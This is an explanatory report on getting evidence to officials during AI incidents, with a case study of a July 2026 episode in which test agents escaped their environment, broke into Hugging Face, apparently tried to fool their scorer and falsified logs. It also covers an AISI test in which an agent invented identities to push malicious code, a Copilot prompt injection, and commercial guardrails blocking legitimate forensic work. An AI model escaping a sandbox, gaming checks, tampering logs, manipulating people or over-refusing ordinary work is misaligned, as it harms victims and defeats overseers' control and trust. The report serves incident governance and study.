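# Getting technical evidence to decision-makers quickly during an AI incident

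## What technical evidence is and how it reaches a decision

In an AI incident, technical evidence is material about what an AI system did, why, and what could happen next. It includes logs, test results, research findings and the model itself. Governments need it to decide whether to warn the public, order a service to stop or leave a company to repair the fault, and they may need it within days. The company that built the system holds most of it, and few people outside that company can read it.

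### Incidents, developers and decision-makers

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or could have done so (a near miss), through misuse, malfunction or unintended action. Official definitions are often narrower. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same divide in legislation. The EU's AI Act counts harms that have happened, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also counts some events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring and so materially raising the risk of catastrophe.

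US agencies, which now write "super intelligence" (SI) where others write "AI", have added a definition of a "control incident". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines it as an incident in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, even if no outsider is affected. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line.

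These differences matter for evidence because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, the definition affects what companies monitor and report. Mature high-risk industries systematically collect data on near misses. AI has no widely adopted system for doing this, so there may be no record of a near miss for an official to request.

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. SB 53's legal definition, according to the National Law Review, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A decision-maker is a minister, official or regulator with authority to act on an incident. It may be unclear who has that authority. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who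 would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers could stop it. They found no existing resource that answers such questions systematically across a wide range of scenarios.

Four organisations stand between developers and decision-makers often enough to need an introduction:

- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and, by its own description, priority access to top models.
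- CAISSI, in full the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the AI testing centre of the US standards agency NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. Until 2026 its name was CAISI.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.
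- METR is a US nonprofit that evaluates models and investigates incidents, among them the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Four kinds of evidence

**Incident records** show what happened. For an agent, the central record is the activity log, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines as a record of all the agent's inputs and outputs. It holds the instructions the agent received, the web pages it read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each. The part covering a single run is called a transcript. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the degree of autonomy the agent had in practice and the agent's memory, which needs tamper-resistant recording because it can change over time.

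The developer usually holds the most evidence, while the business that deployed the agent, the cloud host and the victim may each hold some. Copying a log takes minutes, but removing private user data and trade secrets from it takes longer, and logs can expire in the meantime. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing by default.

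A security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had let the instructions through, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish them from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These faults may need different repairs, so without the logs and reasoning traces, nobody outside Microsoft could judge whether the company's patch fixed the right one.

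**Evaluation results** come from structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers hold most of them, but government testers also have their own. NIST, for example, lists 2026 assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. A finished evaluation can reach a minister the same day, but it was designed before the incident, to answer other questions. A study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), adds that models may operate differently under test than in use, and that independent validation of developers' own detection methods is limited. A new test aimed at the incident has to wait until the testers can use the model.

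**The model itself** allows investigators to replay events, but they need the same version, settings and surrounding software as on the day of the incident. A willing developer could give them remote access within hours. Handing over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a much more serious step because whoever has them can run the model without the developer.

Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download them. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Researchers who lack access to a closed model can therefore study an open-weight model as a rough stand-in. This helps them learn what such systems can do, but it is poor evidence of why a particular closed model behaved as it did.

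**Research** is the evidence that moves most easily when it is public, since anyone can read it at once and the only delay is in finding and judging it. Unpublished findings move less freely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a March 2025 agreement under which the industry body's members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments, so a finding could reach a competitor before a regulator.

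### The path from alarm to decision

Evidence passes through seven steps: detection, attribution, notification, access, vetting, summary and advice.

Detection means noticing that something is wrong. Developers run automated monitors, but these miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Attribution means establishing which system caused the event and whose system it is. A developer watching its own agents may know immediately, but a victim who sees only hostile traffic may need days. Notification means telling an authority about the event.

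Access lets investigators see the records and test results, or use the model. Vetting checks whether the evidence is authentic, complete and correctly interpreted. A summary then condenses the findings and any relevant research into something an official can read in the time available. The last step is advice, in which experts explain what the evidence implies for the options being considered and answer the decision-maker's questions, as the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) does for ministers.

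Official guidance is most developed for the company's part of this process. The ten voluntary practices for developers from NIST, NSA and CISA include collecting and retaining evidence and notifying government, but they do not cover how officials should turn what they receive into advice. The guidance for companies is also incomplete. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

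### Why some time savings gain nothing

Some steps can run at the same time, but others must wait for earlier ones to finish. For example, nobody can vet a log before it arrives. The total delay is therefore the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps, which project managers call the critical path. It can be calculated from each step's finishing time, which is the step's own duration plus the latest finishing time among the steps it waits for.

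Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital group's booking system. The group does not report the break-in until it knows whose agent was responsible. Meanwhile, a university team starts summarising existing research on similar attacks as soon as the alarm is raised.

| Step | Waits for | Days needed | Finishes on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | detection | 3 | 4 |
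| Notification | attribution | 1 | 5 |
| Access | notification | 4 | 9 |
| Vetting | access | 3 | 12 |
| Summary of research | detection | 5 | 6 |
| Advice | vetting and summary | 1 | 13 |

The steps add up to 18 days of work, but the minister gets advice on day 13 because the summary was written alongside the other steps. If the university team bought better software and finished its summary in one day instead of five, the minister would still wait until day 13, since the advisers cannot start before the vetting ends on day 12. If instead the developer and the government had agreed the terms of access before any incident, access would take one day instead of four, and the advice would arrive on day 10.

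The critical path can also change. If attribution, access and vetting each took one day, vetting would end on day 5 and the decision would then have to wait for the summary on day 6. Speeding up the summary would then save time, but speeding up access further would not.

Changing the order of steps can save time without anyone working faster. If the hospital reports on the first day, before it knows whose agent it was, notification and attribution overlap and the minister gains a day, though the report will contain less. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the companies that would have to file such reports, warns that deadlines that require a finished analysis of causes will make that analysis premature and unreliable. The European Commission's draft template for incident reports addresses much of that objection. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the template requires only a likely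 cause at first and leaves the definitive one to a final report.

Real incidents are less orderly than the table. Vetting may reveal a gap in the logs, and investigators then have to request them again. This adds days to the longest chain of steps, which delays the decision by the same number of days.

### The comparison with a pandemic

People who plan for AI incidents often look to COVID-19 for lessons. During the pandemic, ministers had to make urgent decisions based on immature science, while researchers produced new work faster than officials could read it. Having prepared for the wrong emergency made matters worse. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus.

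The science of AI behaviour is immature in a similar way. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to the model and its training history, but could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control over an AI system, or on which warning signs would be best. An official who asks for a firm answer in the first week of an AI incident may find that nobody inside or outside the company has one.

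The comparison fails because evidence about an AI incident is often less widely held. Once the coronavirus had spread, hospitals, public laboratories and universities in many countries had their own samples and patient data. If one laboratory was slow or mistaken, another could test the same claim on its own material. After an AI incident, the decisive records often belong to one company, whose own conduct may be in question. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident response as led primarily by the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams. The people who contain the damage therefore work beside the people who must protect the company from liability, and both have a say in what the company releases. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

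This contrast has exceptions. In the first weeks of the pandemic, Chinese laboratories and authorities controlled most of the early samples, and the rest of the world depended on what they chose to release. Victims of an AI incident may have useful logs of their own. AI investigators also have one advantage over epidemiologists, who had to infer the course of infection from partial data and could not rerun an outbreak. A developer that has kept complete logs and the exact version of its model can trace an agent's actions one by one and try to reproduce them. Anyone else needs the developer's consent, or a legal power to compel it, to do the same.

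## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: who knew what, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this, and by its own account it did not find out for about a week. Both companies later published dated accounts, and outside investigators examined part of OpenAI's records, so we can establish what each company knew on most of the important days. Much less is public about what governments knew.

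### The main dates

The table counts days from 11 July, when the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's systems. Most dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July.

| Date | Day | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | −46 | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | That team |
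| 27 June | −14 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test, which continues | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 July | −6 | Another alert leads responders to a compromised internal system | OpenAI's responders, and the software's vendor from 6 July |
| 11–13 July | 0–2 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account |
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent | The public and law enforcement |
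| 19 July | 8 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert that seems unrelated | OpenAI's responders |
| 20 July | 9 | The companies compare findings and trace the attack to OpenAI's agents | Both companies |
| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 23 July | 12 | A White House official says the president's technology adviser is monitoring events | The White House |
| 29 July | 18 | OpenAI announces an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | The public |
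| 26 August | 46 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs | The public |
| 2 September | 53 | A member of Congress tells OpenAI that its answers are insufficient | The public |

It took nine days from the start of the compromise to establish whose agents had broken in, and 46 days for an independent account to appear. Press reports give the first figure as a week because attribution came seven days after the compromise ended on 13 July. The independent account appeared 37 days after attribution, so even if OpenAI had recognised its own agents on the first day, the account would still have taken more than five weeks if the remaining steps had taken as long as they did.

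The 46 days measure how long the public waited. A government could have received evidence privately before then. However, the member of Congress who had asked for the logs still did not have them on day 53.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had at least three warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents communicating with one another and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the same kind of cybersecurity test that later led to the break-in. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

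On 5 July, after an internal system failed, responders found that it had been compromised at the administrator level. They took it offline the same day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July, OpenAI reported a flaw in the software to its vendor. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the activity that eventually reached Hugging Face began on 8 July.

Detection had therefore worked more than once. The failure was in getting the signals from the people who saw them to the people who could have judged what they meant. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not see the significance of the agents' communications. The responders treated the July event as a conventional security problem and dealt with it quickly, but they did not address the more important fact that agents under test had been cooperating to get around their limits.

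OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a test. It also concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight is a reasonable defence for May, when the behaviour was new, but a weaker one for 5 July, because the responders knew of a confirmed compromise and the tests restarted two days later.

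OpenAI reviewed its logs and traced the first known case of agents leaving an arbitrary file on the internal system to 20 April, 91 days before it identified its agents as the attackers. A company that kept such logs for only 30 days could not have found this case.

The record of this period may be incomplete. In a letter published in August, fifteen state attorneys general cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests and that OpenAI employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data their evaluations produced (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). A month later, Representative Casar, who had asked for the logs, wrote that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied the reports about monitoring (Casar, 2026).

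### How the companies identified the agents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, after a weekend in which the agents had moved through several of its internal systems. It later changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. Hugging Face could tell from its log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack, but not which model the agent was running on.

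Hugging Face needed AI models to read that much material quickly. It first sent the logs to frontier models through commercial services, whose providers it did not name. The models' safety guardrails blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

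Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost to the blocked requests. By 21 July OpenAI had accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted security teams access to its models' cyber capabilities, but the forensic work was already well under way. A government laboratory that received the same logs could be blocked by the same guardrails. Hugging Face advised having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own infrastructure before an incident, and this advice applies equally to public investigators.

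Meanwhile OpenAI had read about the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents inside its own network. Their activity there had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and at first nothing connected the two. But while investigating that activity, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

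Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that OpenAI was examining. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, also dates OpenAI's realisation to this exchange.

The two companies thus made the attribution by comparing their evidence. Hugging Face had the server name, which pointed to OpenAI, but neither company has said whether anyone recognised it before 20 July. OpenAI had the agents' records but no reason to search them for Hugging Face until an unrelated alert prompted its staff to look. Without that alert, the nine days might have been much longer. Neither company said that a government agency helped make the match, although Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. An agency that had the server name and knew whom to ask might have made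 the connection sooner.

The press gave a somewhat different chronology. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which relays a Reuters investigation, dated the companies' first communication to 20 July, citing four people, including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf. This is compatible with OpenAI's date of 17 July if Wolf and the others did not count a customer's enquiry. The accounts of when OpenAI realised its role are harder to reconcile. Two people told Reuters that it did so once Hugging Face had published on 16 July, which could be up to four days earlier than OpenAI says. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies, without specifying them. The matching credentials support OpenAI's later date, but they show only when the companies confirmed the link, not when somebody at OpenAI first suspected it.

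### What governments knew

The FBI was probably the first government body to hear of the attack. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies", but did not name them or give a date. Fox Business reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before hearing from OpenAI about the attack. The FBI therefore knew by 20 July and most likely by 16 July, but Hugging Face could not yet have told it whose agents were responsible. The FBI declined to comment.

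Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) quoted an official as saying on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Reuters did not report when he was briefed or by whom. OpenAI had publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, so the White House may have learned of it from the news.

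There is no public date for when CAISSI, the US testing centre formerly called CAISI, learned of the incident. OpenAI's account of the response lists its outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and the software vendor, but no government body. OpenAI also said that it was regularly briefing its board's safety committee. On 10 August, Casar asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency, and later reported that its reply of 31 August named none. CAISSI may have heard confidentially under its voluntary agreements with developers, but without a public date, outsiders cannot check whether those agreements worked when they were needed. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats the case as evidence that the US needs better requirements for sharing information.

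It is equally unclear when AISI learned of the incident, but it had already evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) cited AISI's finding that such models were increasingly able to sustain long and complex cyber operations. British officials could therefore have known on the first day what the model was capable of, even without records of what it had done.

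Other decision-makers worked mainly from public information. On 23 July, members of Congress proposed one bill to let federal authorities halt AI models and another to require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The next day, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had yet disclosed the exact date of the attack. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July.

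The fifteen attorneys general wrote on 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI's disclosure. They based their description of events on "public reporting" such as stories by Reuters and the BBC and a technical timeline from Hugging Face. They demanded that OpenAI preserve eleven categories of material and stop the type of evaluation that led to the attack. They had legal powers that journalists lack, but they cited much the same evidence as journalists did.

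OpenAI took three weeks to reply to Casar's letter of 10 August. The reply referred to published reports and a conference talk but did not include the logs. On 2 September, Casar responded with nine sets of questions that OpenAI had not answered, including how often its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet and what had happened to the data they took.

### How the account changed

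Anyone who relied on OpenAI's first disclosure had to revise their view several times. On 21 July the company described an attack on Hugging Face. A week later it added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. By 23 July it reported having shut down all work involving the family of research models that drove the attack, but it then identified another version and shut it down on 29 July. A minister who asked on 24 July whether the models were still running might have received an honest but wrong answer.

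The explanation of the agents' motive changed too. OpenAI wrote in July that they had been fixated on obtaining the solutions to their test. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting them as legitimate. METR and Redwood also gave a first measure of the scale, finding that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and some 700 of them took part in the attack.

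These findings appeared 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure and could change what a regulator decides to do. The obvious remedy for agents stealing answers is to protect the answers better. But if the agents set out to deceive the scorer and tamper with the logs of their own actions, regulators also have to ask how far they can trust test results and records from such models. On 3 August, the attorneys general had stated as fact that the agents wanted to steal an answer key, repeating the best account then available.

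### Other incidents in 2026

AISI had its own incident a week after OpenAI's disclosure. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI identified no resulting harm, so this was a near miss.

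The delays were much shorter at AISI. Its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. On 19 July, OpenAI had taken about five and a half hours from its alert to begin stopping the runs. AISI also had no difficulty identifying the source, because the agents were its own. The maintainer had only invented identities to work from and could hardly have guessed that the code came from a British government test.

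AISI had made its findings public by 6 August, at most nine days after detection, whereas OpenAI's full report came 37 days after attribution. The comparison is somewhat skewed in AISI's favour, since it had far fewer runs to review and was still investigating when it published. Its speed was also partly luck, because it had no system built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and the alert came from general network monitoring.

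The incident also affected the government's supply of evidence. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models when ministers had good reason to want new tests. It also had to investigate itself while the government needed its advice on OpenAI.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. Meta's became public in early August, when eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) discussed it alongside the OpenAI and AISI incidents.

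### The UK government's statement

The British government gave Parliament its account on 7 September, in written statement HCWS314, *Artificial intelligence update*, by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). The statement came 48 days after OpenAI's disclosure and 12 days after the reports by OpenAI and the outside investigators, although the House of Commons does not usually sit in August. Narayan named OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as the sources of the reported incidents but did not mention Meta. He described the incidents together, so it is hard to tell which details belong to Anthropic's.

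Narayan wrote that all of the incidents arose in testing or development environments, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some environments were misconfigured, and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told that they were in a simulation and continued to believe it after reaching the real internet. Narayan concluded that existing security practices, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

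OpenAI's chronology gives some reason to doubt this. Its monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued. More monitoring would have produced more alerts, but someone with the authority to act would still have had to recognise their importance. Narayan also noted that the organisations affected in each incident had met their jurisdictions' cyber security standards, so compliance had not been enough to protect them.

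The government announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not say when the government had learned of any of the incidents, or from whom. Three days earlier Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether Narayan thought them adequate. The statement of 7 September addressed neither question.

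OpenAI disclosed more cases in September and October, including some that it had discovered months late. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, said that AI agents had by then also "accessed government systems".

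## Notification: when a developer must tell the government

OpenAI chose to disclose its role in the July attack. California already had a law requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents, but the state's emergency office concluded that this one did not qualify. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027, and the EU has its own rules. How early a government hears of an incident depends more on which events these laws cover than on their deadlines.

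### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of findings and threat information among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the event and repairing the damage.

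OpenAI did two of these in early July, when it took its compromised system offline (response) and told the software's vendor about the flaw (information sharing). Its published accounts mention no report to a government at that stage. A spokesperson later told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but the public does not know when or with which authorities.

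The Forum wants to keep sharing and reporting separate because companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty. It also warns that a duty to report does not give the authority any capacity to respond.

### What the laws require

A reporting duty must specify who reports, which events count, when the reporting period starts, who receives the report and what it contains. The table compares four sets of rules. The US entries are based on the legal texts: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), part of the state's RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

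The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and a code of practice sets deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary, so a provider may show in another way that it complies with the Act. The deadlines below come from the same nonprofit's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) and from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary.

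| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Which events | Four categories of "critical safety incident" | Same four | Same four | Serious incidents, including disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches |
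| Clock starts | On discovering the incident | On determining that it happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | On having facts that support a reasonable belief | On becoming aware of it |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, up to 15 for others |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No equivalent in the summaries |
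| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | AI Office |
| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, a short statement, any link to internal use | Same | Date, why it qualifies, a short statement | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, fixes and root cause |
| Follow-up | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Updates every 4 weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

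The July chronology shows how much the deadline can matter. If a law had covered the internal compromise that OpenAI's responders found on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

When the reporting period starts can matter just as much. California's law does not define "discovering", so a developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when its investigation ends. New York and Illinois make that argument harder by starting the period at a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The EU code similarly covers harm that a model is "reasonably suspected" of causing, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

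In all three states, the 24-hour rule applies only when an event fits one of the four categories of "critical safety incident" and poses an imminent risk to life. A developer that found its agents inside a hospital's network, with nobody yet hurt, might not have to report it within a day.

The state reports can also be very short, because none of the three laws requires the developer to name the model, state whether the harm is continuing or include any logs in the first report. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the yearly anonymised summaries begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The recipients may pass reports to other parts of government but do not have to, so a report could meet every requirement without reaching anyone who can act on it.

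California, Illinois and New York fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers also have to report. The fines are modest for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, as does Illinois law.

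### Was the July incident reportable?

The states define a critical safety incident in identical terms. An event must fit one of these categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
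3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, quickly ruled out the first three because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the threshold. They examined the fourth more closely. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents got around its restrictions to complete a test with stolen information. But the agents might also have just used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did.

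Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. But KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording favours Arnold and Llerena's reading, because the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

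They found that increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to satisfy. An intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk somewhat. But the incident arguably still meets the condition. The law's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. The harm was not on a catastrophic scale, but the law requires only evidence of increased risk.

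Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In the remarks Mission Local quoted, neither explained which condition the attack had not met.

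Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published findings that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs and attacked Hugging Face mainly to fool the test's scorer. Those findings make the argument for deception much stronger than it was in July. They do not settle the question of catastrophic risk, so the office might well reach the same conclusion again, but its finding should not be read as a judgment on the full evidence.

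Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the fourth category is circular. A developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event reveals a greater risk, until someone has investigated. The law therefore makes the duty to report depend on facts that the report was supposed to help uncover.

The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit better because its wording does not require injury. However, OpenAI does not mention a report to the AI Office in its published accounts, and the European Commission could not yet enforce the rules in July.

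### OpenAI's request to change the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger security requirements throughout a model's development.

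This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face without any need to argue about deception or catastrophe. It would probably not have covered the compromise of 5 July, which affected OpenAI's own system. In that case, a government would have had no right to hear about the incident until an outside company became a victim.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI was amused by OpenAI's change of position but welcomed the request. The Next Web reported that Calvin thought it useful for OpenAI itself to tell lawmakers that unreleased models can cause harm, an idea still new to them. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on 3 August for mandatory disclosure of such attacks.

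Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, raised the main objection. He argued that the cost of extra staff and monitoring would protect established companies from newer competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar point to California's governor in 2025, when it was asking for fewer state rules. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway.

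The objection is stronger against compulsory monitoring than against reporting. Monitoring every training run takes engineers and computing power, and OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays". Once a company knows about an event, sending a short statement to a state office costs very little. California could therefore widen the reporting duty even if it found monitoring too expensive to require of smaller developers. Politico doubted there was time for either, because the legislature was in the last days of its session.

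### Reporting when a safety claim fails

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier system. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. If an event weakened one of those claims, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, whether or not the event caused harm.

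Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help people without cybersecurity expertise attack critical infrastructure, and supports the claim with a study in which novices did no better with the model than without it. The developer then discovers that the model is guiding someone through an attack on an electricity substation. Under Ortega's proposal, the developer would have to report this immediately, whether or not the attack succeeds, because it contradicts the claim.

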